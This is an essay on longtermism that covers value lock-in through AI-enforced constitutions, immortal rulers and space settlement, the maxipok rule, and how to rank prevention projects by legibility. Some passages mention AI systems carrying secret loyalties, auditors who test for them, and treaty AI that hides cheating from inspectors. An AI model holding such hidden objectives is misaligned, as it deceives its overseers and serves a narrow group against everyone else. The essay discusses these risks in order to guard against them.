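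Path dependence is the broader idea that where a society ends up depends on what happened along the way. If the war had raised one constitution's chance only from 25% to 30%, the result would still be path-dependent, but few people would call it lock-in. MacAskill sees no sharp line between the two and treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence. To answer premise 3, he needs effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be. The poverty that Dell traced to forced labour in colonial Peru could easily not have happened, but it has lasted only centuries and nobody could have predicted it.

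Other writers use the term "lock-in" more narrowly. Under a definition from Riedel, which appears in *what is lock in*, values are locked in if a single AGI makes the world's highest-level decisions and its values never change. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term only for states that civilisation is extremely unlikely to leave. People who disagree about how likely lock-in is may therefore have different events in mind.

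### How AI could stop a society from changing

The most detailed proposal is a constitution that AI enforces. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then stores copies of that AGI in many places. It makes every military and police robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal robots. As the working AI systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret what they wrote.

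Copying is very good protection against accidents. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of failing in any year, and engineers replace lost copies at the end of the year, the chance of losing all five in one year is one in ten billion.

For the plan to work, developers must be able to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend and confirm that they have succeeded. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Someone must also control enough force to put the AGI in charge, and be willing to hand that force over. If developers can't control an AGI's goals, lock-in could still happen, but it would preserve the AGI's own goals.

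Rival countries could do something similar by treaty, without either dominating the world. Each would have to be sure that the other's military AI systems would uphold the treaty, which may be hard. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* cites a 2015 programming contest that asked for software that seemed to inspect nuclear warheads honestly but secretly cheated. The winning program let an object containing very little fissile material pass as a warhead. A country could hide similar tricks in a jointly built AI system, which is much harder to read than ordinary code.

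A ruler who never died would depend less on institutions. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Doctors might also learn to stop ordinary bodies from ageing. At least one of these technologies has to work, and the ruler still has to survive coups and keep wanting the same things for thousands of years. Future rulers might keep their goals fixed by editing their own minds, much as a religious zealot might choose to make a belief unshakeable. Immortality would also give rulers a stronger selfish reason to plan for the year 3000, because they could expect to be alive then.

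Mortal rulers could instead control what their successors value. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were designed to be loyal wouldn't need to spy on them. But designers would have to predict how a mind's preferences would change with years of experience. Either one group would also have to control the designs, or the various designers would have to want much the same thing.

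Designers could agree without a dictator forcing them to. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who made sure their children agreed with them would end it, perhaps with the best intentions.

A regime is also safer if no rival can interfere with it. During the industrial revolution, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi notes that a similar leap could take the United States or China from roughly 15% to 95%. One country would dominate only if others didn't grow along with it and were unable or unwilling to stop it. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

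A country that avoided all change today would fall behind its neighbours, but a government that ruled the world would have no neighbours to fall behind. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that avoiding all change is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

Space settlement might make the distribution of power permanent even if nobody ruled the world. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to cross an enormous distance and hit targets from light years away, while the defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first groups to claim the stars might then keep them indefinitely. Under a finders-keepers rule, the stars would go to whoever was most powerful at the time, while an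 auction would favour the richest.

This requires technology to favour defence permanently, whereas castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way past them. It also requires a point at which the claims become final. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, tentatively expects that faster probes would overtake the first ones. That depends on how fast the first ones are. On a journey of 1,000 light years, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would beat one travelling at 90% even if it left a century later. But no probe could beat one travelling at 99% if it left more than about ten years later.

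Ben Millwood, commenting on Hutchinson's post, used space settlement to question whether extinction is special. If the distance between settlements protects humanity from disasters, it should also protect each settlement from conquests and revolutions, so ideas and social structures might be as likely to last as humanity. Millwood admits that someone could still reasonably think extinction is special. One reason would be that a settlement can change its own institutions without outside help. Distance alone therefore doesn't lock in anyone's values, although it could protect a regime that was already secure at home.

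### From ten years to for ever

A group could achieve permanent control in stages. The leaders of a world government might at first have a high chance of keeping power for ten years, but not for much longer. If they use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on, their rule could become permanent. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The calculation is the same as for humanity's survival, except that the periods are terms of office rather than centuries. The table compares three hypothetical regimes, each with a 10% chance of falling in its first ten years.

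| Regime | In power after 150 years | After about 10,000 years | After about 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every term lasts ten years and carries a 10% risk | 21% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Each term is twice as long as the last, and still carries a 10% risk | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| Each term is twice as long as the last and carries half the risk | 82% | 81% | 81% |

If the risk halves each time, the regime faces nearly all its danger in the first 150 years. Thorstad's objection therefore applies to this time of perils too, because the risk has to fall quickly and stay low. Longtermists who expect technology to make humanity safe from extinction need some reason to think it won't also make rulers safe from rebellion, though new inventions might help rebels more than rulers.

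People may already have begun to steer the distant future. MacAskill's example is the founders of the United States, who wrote liberal values into their constitution. Those values have survived in recognisable form for well over two centuries and have gained power. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence, and AI then enforces institutions based on the same ideas, the founders will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have liked. At least one founder, John Adams, was thinking on this scale. In a remark that Assadi quotes, he predicted in 1787 that America's institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and said it was vital that they begin right.

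The example shows how a few people's choices could matter for a very long time, but it is weak evidence that anyone can plan such influence. The founders knew nothing of AI. Their effect on the far future would depend on a race that the United States might lose, or might win under a government that ignored the constitution. Many of their contemporaries were also less successful. France went through several constitutions in the 1790s alone, and the people who wrote them may have hoped for just as much influence.

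### Steering as a near-term project

If lock-in is coming, someone could influence the year 3000 by influencing an event that may happen within a few decades, because the new institutions would then preserve the result. They would not have to predict how almost forty generations will react. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), MacAskill compared this to billiards. A law on the rights of digital minds might not last, but it could affect what people decide when they settle the question permanently.

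Some projects of this kind do fairly well on the tests for legibility. *Here Are The Pathways* lists ways to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power, including audits for secret loyalties, which are hidden objectives that make an AI system favour a particular person or group. Outsiders could check whether a company had let the auditors in, and they could plant a secret loyalty in a test system to see whether the auditors found it. Such a project looks much more like the pathogen treaty than like the campaign to improve values in the year 3000.

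Even a small chance of lock-in makes a reform much more valuable. In the earlier comparison, preventing extinction was worth 20,000 times as much as an ordinary reform, mostly because the reform made a difference for only a century on average. If the reform also had a 5% chance of lasting as long as humanity, prevention would be worth only about 390 times as much. This argument doesn't apply to reforms that have no bearing on any lock-in event.

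### How much this century will settle

MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If the value of the future depended on three independent, equally important coin tosses, and this century settled one of them, the variance would fall by a third.

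MacAskill attributes most of this one-third reduction in variance to things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Those two dangers together would account for less than a sixth of the total variance, and other events for more than a sixth. The one-third figure is his personal judgement, with no model or data set behind it. It also isn't an estimate of how much people can influence, because events that nobody could predict or control might settle that third of the variance this century.

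In the symposium on 17 March 2025, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked MacAskill whether the case for improving the future depends on significant confidence that a lock-in event will happen soon. Mogensen said that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions seem far more likely to fade unless such an event preserves them. MacAskill agreed that the case does depend on this, and said he thought lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely than extinction this century". He expected it to come through AI-enforced institutions, including immortal rulers, or through star systems that are easy to defend. Mogensen replied that his gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, but that a lot might depend on what lock-in means and he hadn't thought about it much.

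What counts as extinction matters as much. MacAskill gave a 1–5% chance that all intelligent life originating on Earth would pass a point of no return this century, after which no other species would ever replace humanity. Mogensen doubted that another species would develop a technological culture like ours, so he thought a pandemic that killed every human might well be such a point. Another participant, Greg Colbourn, put the chance of misaligned superintelligence wiping out the biosphere this century at about 90% unless a global moratorium prevented it. He didn't think AI successors would count as life that matters morally.

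MacAskill's later statements differ. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from January 2026, says only that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. In a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, and the chance of an event that meaningfully affects civilisation's long-term value at over 50%. He said the second figure would be somewhat lower for events whose effects are predictable. The gap comes largely from how he defined the two categories. The second includes an AI takeover, and might include human extinction if another species eventually replaced us.

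Likelihood is only part of the comparison. Extinction destroys nearly everything that people hope for, while a lock-in could be good, bad or only slightly different from what would have happened anyway. A 20% chance of lock-in matters more than a 2% chance of extinction only if someone can make a large enough difference to how the lock-in turns out.

### What could keep the future open

The most direct objection is that an AGI's goals might drift. Backups guard against damage to one copy, but not against a mistake that every copy shares. An AGI that enforces a constitution for a million years will also face questions its drafters never considered, such as whether two copies of the same mind get one vote or two. Engineers could reload the original AGI and ask it, but it may have no good answer. Small differences in interpretation could eventually add up to a very different society, so it is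 doubtful that anyone could preserve a detailed plan for millions of years. Drift is weaker evidence that the future would stay open, since a regime could change a great deal and still rule out most of what was once possible.

Rivals might overthrow the regime before it became secure. Hutchinson accepts that AI could make lock-in easier, because dictatorships have often ended with the dictator's natural death. But she notes that new technologies have often upset the balance of power and undone what came before, and that advanced AI will bring them unusually fast. MacAskill answers that this turmoil will end once people have invented nearly everything. If he is right, someone who acts just before it ends has a better chance of lasting influence than someone who acts now, whose work has to survive the most turbulent period in history.

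The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so an order from one side would take at least 100,000 years to reach the other. No ruler could govern the galaxy with such delays, but a ruler could send a copy of the same AGI to every star with the same instructions. The copies would learn separately and might diverge. Even so, each might keep the territory it started with, and the future would still depend on who sent the first ships.

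Evolutionary pressure is the hardest to dismiss. Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, though nobody had chosen this for humanity. Digital minds that could copy and modify themselves might evolve much faster. In an extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might even stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete.

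Assadi sees three possible escapes. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage (*W*), countries could coordinate to ban them (*C*), or defence could become so strong that a society could safely ignore its competitors (*D*). If competition decides the future whenever none of these exists, then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \geq P(\text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } C)$$

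The bars mean "given that", so the last term is the chance of no strong defence given neither a world government nor strong coordination. The formula also applies only if humanity has avoided extinction and AI takeover. Someone who sets the three terms at 60%, 70% and 70% must accept at least a 29% chance of an evolutionary future. To get the minimum below 1% with three equal terms, they would have to give each escape a nearly 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones had failed.

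Competition threatens people's ability to choose what lasts, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent lock-in. If technology stopped advancing, whichever practices gave an advantage might dominate forever. That would count as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, even though nobody had wanted it. Assadi's ways of escaping competition also closely resemble MacAskill's mechanisms for lock-in. A government strong enough to free the world from competition could also impose its own values permanently.

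### Which way to push

Someone who knew the date of an irreversible vote would still have to decide how to vote. The American constitution, for example, prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade amendments to that clause until then. If Madison had had an AGI to enforce the founders' intentions for ever, it might have preserved slavery along with free speech. People designing a permanent constitution today could make equally bad mistakes without recognising them.

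Preventing a bad lock-in requires less knowledge than designing a good one. Suppose an open future is worth 50, a good permanent constitution 80 and a bad one 10. Designers should lock in their constitution only if they are more than 57% sure it is good. Stopping a would-be dictator whose regime would be worth 10 gains 40, and nobody has to know what the best constitution would be. One reason to expect such regimes to be bad, according to MacAskill, is that the people likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

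MacAskill made much the same distinction in *What We Owe the Future*, in a passage quoted by Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). If lock-in is going to happen whatever anyone does, he would push for open-minded and morally exploratory values, but he thinks it would be even better to remove the risk altogether. The blog's critic finds this politically obtuse and thinks MacAskill pays too little attention to individual conscience. Tyler John, a grantmaker who took part in the symposium, described people who attempt a trajectory change as really trying to seize power over the long-term future on behalf of their own values. He called this description cynical and oversimplified, but roughly his own view.

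Well-meaning people will be tempted to entrench their values too. A liberal government that declines to do so risks fascists winning power later and entrenching theirs. MacAskill notes that restraint might therefore seem morally reckless. As in the race to build superintelligence, each side may need some assurance that the others will also hold back.

One option is to delay lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests treaties that lapse unless countries renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming territory in space. The alternative is to improve whatever gets locked in, for example by spreading power more widely in the institutions that govern AGI. Delay requires less confidence about which values are best, and it gives people time to learn more, but it has to keep succeeding. If the chance of a bad lock-in is 10% per century, the chance of avoiding one for ten centuries is only 35%. A permanent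 ban on lock-in would need permanent enforcement, which would itself be a form of lock-in.

Competition might also shape an open future. Assadi doubts that people can do much about this, because the more history depends on competitive pressure, the less it depends on anyone's good decisions. A world government could relieve the pressure, but it could also become a global tyranny with no outside power to challenge it. He thinks coordination between countries may be more promising. A project to promote such coordination could do fairly well on the legibility tests, since outsiders could see who had signed an agreement and whether they were keeping to it. But outsiders would also have to judge whether the agreement was keeping the future open or starting to close it.

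## Choosing longtermist projects

A project can pass most tests for legibility and still be a mistake. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups could make a pathogen that kills everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. Governments could cut that risk to zero by forming a strong world government. But it would lock in more authoritarian control and allow less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times.

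The formula from the first section separates these two effects. MacAskill and Assadi call the gain from changing the chance of catastrophe a project's existential impact, and the gain from changing the value of a surviving future its trajectory impact. If a surviving future without the world government is worth 1, then

$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{(1-0.99)\times 1}_{\text{existential impact}} + \underbrace{1\times(0.95-1)}_{\text{trajectory impact}} = 0.01 - 0.05 = -0.04$$

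Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Yet anyone following maxipok should support the world government, because it gives humanity the best chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and a 5% loss is too small to count as one. On these figures, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. (It might do so if the danger lasted. At 1% per century, humanity has a 94.1% chance of surviving six centuries, so a government that removed the risk for all six would come out slightly ahead.)

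Evidence about the 1% is easier to find than evidence about the 5%, so officials who had to defend their decision with evidence would be tempted to treat the 5% as zero. Easily found evidence is a good reason to trust one estimate more than another, but it doesn't justify leaving the less certain one out.

### If survival were enough

Trajectory impact would always be small, and ignoring it would do little harm, if futures fell into two clusters, one close to worthless and the other close to the best possible, and nobody could move the future anywhere in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this condition Dichotomy. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves a worthless future, and every other future is worth 98 out of 100. Eliminating the risk would gain 19.6, while making every surviving future perfect would gain 1.6. In Forethought's illustration from the first section, where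 a surviving future was worth 10, eliminating the risk gained 2 and making every surviving future perfect gained 72.

Bostrom has suggested that a reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to ideal. People who became extremely rich might also run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on doing good, even if they cared about it only a little. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that they might instead collect star systems, compete to be the richest or keep building temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what would be best and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

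Dichotomy might also hold if there were a fairly low limit on how good a future could be. A hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people on an unspoilt Earth might already be close to that limit. But there doesn't seem to be a similar limit on how bad a future could be, since one with ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, so even a tiny chance that someone would fill them with suffering could outweigh everything good about survival. People who held this view might have to favour extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok's supporters want.

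Finally, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. If pleasure is what matters, one kind of mind might produce far more of it per unit of energy than any other, and a civilisation that built other kinds would miss out on nearly all the pleasure it could have created. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half the respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. But people's sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best use is so far ahead of the rest.

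They have two further objections, which apply whatever the reason for believing Dichotomy. One is that different groups may control different parts of space. If half the resources went to people who used them perfectly and half to people who wasted them, the future would be half as good as possible, and shifting a few per cent of the resources to the first group would make it a few per cent better. This objection works best if there are only a few large groups, since the average across thousands of independent groups might be hard for anyone to change.

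The other objection is based on uncertainty. Someone who thinks the two numerical examples equally likely should expect to gain 10.8 from eliminating the risk and 36.8 from making surviving futures perfect. The order reverses if everything is worth ten times as much when Dichotomy is true, because the expected gains are then 99 and 44. MacAskill and Assadi object to this defence of Dichotomy because anyone who lets a theory dominate on account of its high stakes must also consider theories with even higher stakes, and soon their choices depend on whichever theory has the highest stakes.

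### A rule of thumb and its replacement

Defenders of maxipok could accept all of this and still keep it as the rule of thumb that Bostrom intended. A rule of thumb should be judged by how often it leads people to good choices, compared with other rules they might use. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stronger claim, that when the stakes for the far future are highest, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. One clear exception refutes that claim, but it doesn't show that people who follow maxipok usually choose badly. They would usually choose well if most harmful lock-ins destroyed over nine tenths of the future's value, because those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes.

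Maxipok is also easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that could end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should govern it, or even on how to decide. Donors with different moral views are in a similar position. Still, the world-government case shows that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe can settle political questions permanently, even if its signers didn't intend it to.

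As a replacement, *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes working on "grand challenges", meaning events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include the rights of digital beings and the ownership of space as well as extinction. This standard is less useful for turning projects down, because the backers of almost any project can tell a story that is hard to disprove in which 0.1% of the future's expected value is at stake.

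### What legibility is worth

A foundation that pays for laboratory inspections can stop paying within a year if the inspectors aren't getting in. Its staff can also learn from what went wrong, so their later projects should be better.

An estimate based on evidence also deserves more weight than a guess. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that perhaps people should start out fairly confident that any given choice has an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term prospects, and change their minds very little when the case for a large effect is subjective. A simple statistical model shows how much difference this can make. Score each project by orders of magnitude, so that one worth 100 times some benchmark scores 2 and one worth a million times the benchmark scores 6. If true scores follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation *σ*<sub>*p*</sub>, and errors in the estimates follow one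 with standard deviation *σ*<sub>*e*</sub>, then

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{estimated score}\times\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Suppose *σ*<sub>*p*</sub> is 1. The inspections have an estimated score of 2 and a *σ*<sub>*e*</sub> of 0.5, so their corrected score is 1.6, or about 40 times the benchmark. The values campaign has an estimated score of 6 and a *σ*<sub>*e*</sub> of 3, so its corrected score is 0.6, or about 4 times the benchmark. Their expected values are closer, at about 68 and 43 times the benchmark, because a very uncertain project keeps some chance of being extremely good. The inspections rank higher on both measures, even though the first estimate for the campaign was 10,000 times higher.

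The result reverses if projects differ enormously in value. With a *σ*<sub>*p*</sub> of 3, the corrected scores are about 1.9 for the inspections and 3 for the campaign. Nobody has measured how widely longtermist projects vary, so careful people could disagree about how heavily to discount a guess. The model also leaves out projects that do harm, which is another reason for caution about the campaign.

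Legible projects also tend to attract wider support, often from people who have never thought about the far future. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), Scott Alexander points out that an unaligned AI might kill the people he is talking to, not just their distant descendants. Most projects on pandemics and nuclear weapons likewise address disasters that could happen in the next 10 to 30 years. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* argues that reducing existential risk seems important even without any grand philosophy.

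Alexander does describe a choice in which longtermism would matter. One option is certain to save a billion people from poverty, and the other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive today. A longtermist should clearly choose the second. Alexander doubts that real donors often face such a choice.

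MacAskill replied under the post that this agreement is fragile. If AI progress slowed and the danger to people alive today fell, those who had joined to save their own lives might leave. Others might decide that aligned AI could give them an extremely long and happy life, and that a small risk of extinction was worth taking to get it sooner. Some of them would then work to speed up AI development. Appealing to near-term benefits is therefore a good way to win support for a particular treaty, but a less reliable way to build a movement that will still care about the far future when circumstances change.

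Popularity also makes a project less dependent on any one donor. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Forethought's *Better Futures* calculates that, at that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to make a catastrophe that would kill them all 0.1 percentage points less likely. Agencies use the figure for much smaller trade-offs, and nobody expects the government to spend that much. But public demand for protection could grow a lot as the dangers become obvious, while hardly anyone has a selfish reason to care how people use distant star systems. A donor who pays for an obvious safety measure may only be buying it a few years before a government would have.

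### Work that nobody can measure yet

If donors had insisted on early evidence of results, they might never have funded AI safety. In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell recall that people who wanted to work on AI safety or donate to it once had almost no options outside two small institutes. MacAskill and Trammell were very sceptical that anyone could make progress. Researchers then worked out what to study, machine learning advanced enough for them to test ideas on real systems, and new organisations gave donors more to fund. MacAskill and Trammell say they were wrong, and they expect work on better futures to develop in a similar way.

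People can start on small versions of the large problems. Governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their answer could become a precedent for dividing up the galaxy much later. Similarly, researchers can study what happens when developers give different values to today's models, though they can't yet test which values a superintelligence should have.

The history of AI safety is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the field, like Franklin's bequest, is well known because it succeeded. The number of organisations also measures activity, not how much safer AI has become. A new field also takes years to develop, and MacAskill and Trammell admit that superintelligence may arrive first. In August 2025 they thought work in the most neglected areas looked better if AGI was at least three years away.

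They also argue that problems seldom differ in tractability by more than a factor of about a hundred. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on an ordinary problem solves a tenth of it. If another problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves a hundredth, so solving a tenth takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much money. If a problem is ten times more tractable, a single doubling solves it completely, and people have probably solved most such problems already. The argument is reasonable for problems where more effort reliably helps, but it doesn't apply to the values campaign if its backers can't tell which direction helps.

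MacAskill and Trammell guess that the failure to flourish is about 100 times as large a problem as the failure to survive, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these guesses imply that work on flourishing is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable at the margin as work on survival. Yet the two authors conclude only that the problems are at least "in the same ballpark", and MacAskill says elsewhere in *Better Futures* that he isn't confident that flourishing is the higher priority. Their caution seems wise, because an error in the guess about tractability could easily reverse the result.

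Their argument about which worlds people save is better reasoned. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one. A badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average, the future is worth 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, since that is where most catastrophes would happen. The future they saved is therefore worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% they would have assumed. The numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks bad government causes catastrophes should discount the value of prevention somewhat for this reason.

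### Three estimates from 2021

Calculations by Greaves and MacAskill in 2021 illustrate the tension between legibility and estimated value. They compared antimalarial bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100, with three kinds of prevention. Because their results depend on the expected number of future people, they used a main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup>, a low one of 10<sup>18</sup> and a restricted one of 10<sup>14</sup>.

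| Project | Inputs with data behind them | Inputs that people judged | Lives saved per $100 (main, low and restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining asteroids over 10 km wide | The cost and coverage of past surveys; a one-in-150-million chance of an impact within a century | A $1.2 billion cost to finish; a 1% chance that an impact would cause extinction; a 5% cut in that risk with warning | 300,000; 0.3; 0.00003 |
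| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | World Bank figures on costs | A one-in-22,000 risk of extinction within a century; a 1% cut in it for $250 billion | 200 million; 200; 0.02 |
| AI safety | None, apart from surveys of expert opinion | A 0.1% risk of catastrophe within a century; a 1% cut in it for $1 billion | 1 trillion; 1 million; 100 |

Even the asteroid estimate is partly guesswork. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million by 2012 and tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, but nobody has observed how often a large impact wipes out a technological species. The pandemic figure is much less certain. It is an average of estimates from two methods, and published estimates ranged from one in 600,000 to one in 50.

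AI safety has the least evidence behind it and by far the highest estimated value. On the main estimate, it saves about three million times as many lives per dollar as asteroid detection, so it would still come out ahead if Greaves and MacAskill had overestimated its value by a factor of a million. It is also the only one of the three to beat bednets on the restricted estimate. But the calculation assumes that the money helps. If a safety project speeds up a dangerous AI race, even a small increase in risk means an enormous expected loss, because so many future lives are at stake.

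The AI figures are also out of date. Greaves and MacAskill wrote when only one major foundation had made AI safety a focus, and it was spending less than $30 million a year. Far more money and attention have gone into the field since, which should lower the value of the next $100 unless the risk is higher than they assumed. All three estimates rely on a very large expected future, so Thorstad's objections about later risks apply to each.

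### Six projects compared

The table below assesses six projects on persistence, neglectedness and the four tests for legibility. The entries are judgements, and a different version of a project could do better or worse.

| Project | Target | Mechanism | Direction | Early signs | Persistence | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | Clear | Well understood | Good, though deflection is open to misuse | New objects in the catalogue | Lasts if later risks are low | Low for the largest asteroids, since surveys have found most of them |
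| Pandemic defence | Clear | Mostly understood | Mostly good, if it reveals nothing useful to attackers | Stockpiles, inspections and faster detection | Lasts if later risks are low | Moderate; many health systems lack money |
| An agreement to slow the ASI race | Fairly clear | Partly understood | Disputed; depends on rivals | Signatures and visible data centres | Lasts only if people use the time well | Moderate; widely discussed, with no published agreement |
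| Limits on concentrated power | Fairly clear | Partly understood | Mostly good | Audits and legal checks on those in power | Very long if they prevent a lock-in, otherwise uncertain | High for AI-enabled coups, low for autocracy in general |
| Rules for space resources | Fairly clear | Uncertain; settlers may ignore them | Unclear for permanent rules, better for temporary ones | Treaties and mining laws | Very long if first claims become final | Very high |
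| Promotion of particular values | Vague | Poorly understood | Disputed | Opinion surveys | Probably short without a lock-in | Low; many rivals |

Prevention projects aren't always better than steering projects. It is easier to tell whether limits on concentrated power would help than whether an agreement to slow the ASI race would, because people can know that a dictatorship would be bad without predicting how China would respond to an American slowdown. Someone who accepts the argument for legible projects should therefore consider funding audits for secret loyalties in AI systems, even though the main long-term benefit might be a better future rather than a longer one.

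Pandemic defence looks like the best all-round choice. A single foundation or company can stockpile protective equipment or fund the development of far-UVC lighting, which disinfects air, without waiting for every government to agree. Most projects to steer the distant future directly, by contrast, need regulation, often international. Pandemic defence also helps people now, and much remains to be done, whereas astronomers have already done most of the important work on large asteroids.

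Rules for space resources are the hardest to judge. Few people have thought about the subject, so a sensible proposal might meet little resistance. But whoever becomes able to reach other stars may ignore a treaty signed long before, and by then AI systems may be much better than people at designing the rules. MacAskill and Trammell think work on problems that arise late in the development of AI should often be heavily discounted, but can be worth a lot even after a 90% discount. A temporary ban on claims seems a better first step than permanent rules.

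Neglectedness shouldn't make up for doubt about whether a project would help or harm. The first few million dollars in an empty field usually have more effect than the next few million in a crowded one, but they also do more harm if the project is harmful. If it is unclear whether a neglected project would help, it is a better candidate for research than for a large campaign.

### Paying to find out

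Greaves and MacAskill answer the objection that nobody can influence the far future by arguing that research might find ways to do so. The objection succeeds only if every option available now has a negligible effect and it is almost certain that nobody will ever find a better one. This is a strong reply, though it doesn't show that any particular piece of research will help.

Suppose a slowdown in AI development would gain 10 if rivals joined in and lose 10 if they raced ahead, and a foundation thinks the two equally likely. Paying for the slowdown now has an expected value of zero. The foundation could instead spend a tenth of its money on research that predicts the rivals' response correctly 80% of the time, and spend the rest on the slowdown only if the research predicts they will join in. That has a 50% chance of happening, and the expected gain would then be 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 ×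 10), or 5.4, so the whole plan has an expected value of 2.7.

The research has no value if its predictions are no more accurate than a coin toss, if it comes too late, or if the foundation would do the same thing whatever the results. Research on how rivals have responded to earlier export controls or arms agreements might avoid these problems. Better forecasting also has uses beyond any one project, and Greaves and Tarsney consider it quite neglected.

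Donors can also save their money until they know more about how to use it. A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows 131-fold in a century, as Franklin calculated for Boston and Philadelphia. But trustees may misuse the money and governments may seize it. With a 2% chance each year of losing everything, the fund has a 13% chance of lasting a century, and its expected growth falls to about 17-fold. If the cost of doing a given amount of good also rises by 3% a year as the world gets richer, it will be 19 times as high after a century, and saving can be expected to do slightly less good than giving now. If the annual risk of loss were 1% instead, saving could be expected to do about two and a half times as much good as giving now.

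Greaves and Tarsney think it very plausible that some extra saving for distant generations would be an improvement, because few philanthropists plan that far ahead and most prefer to do good soon. Their argument still holds if a future donor uses the money to help people alive at the time rather than to prevent extinction. But a fund that pays out in 2126 can't stop a pandemic in 2030, so people who expect the greatest danger, or a permanent lock-in, within the next few decades have much less reason to save for later centuries.

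### After the best prevention projects have money

The case for prevention is strongest while cheap, effective work remains. According to Greaves and MacAskill's figures, every $100 that NASA spent on Spaceguard saved 500 million lives in expectation on the main estimate, while the next $100 spent on finding large asteroids would save only 300,000. The value fell by a factor of about 1,700 because the survey succeeded. When a project's progress is easy to measure, it is also easier to see when other work has become more valuable.

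Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two kinds of longtermism. Minimal longtermism is the view that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources towards a few technological dangers, such as engineered pandemics and AI. Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many other ways to improve the far future greatly, and that effects on the far future should decide nearly every choice. On this view, that will remain true for decades even if the world spends, say, more than half its income on such work. The usual arguments support the minimal version, so someone can accept them and still think that a transport minister should plan bus routes for today's passengers.

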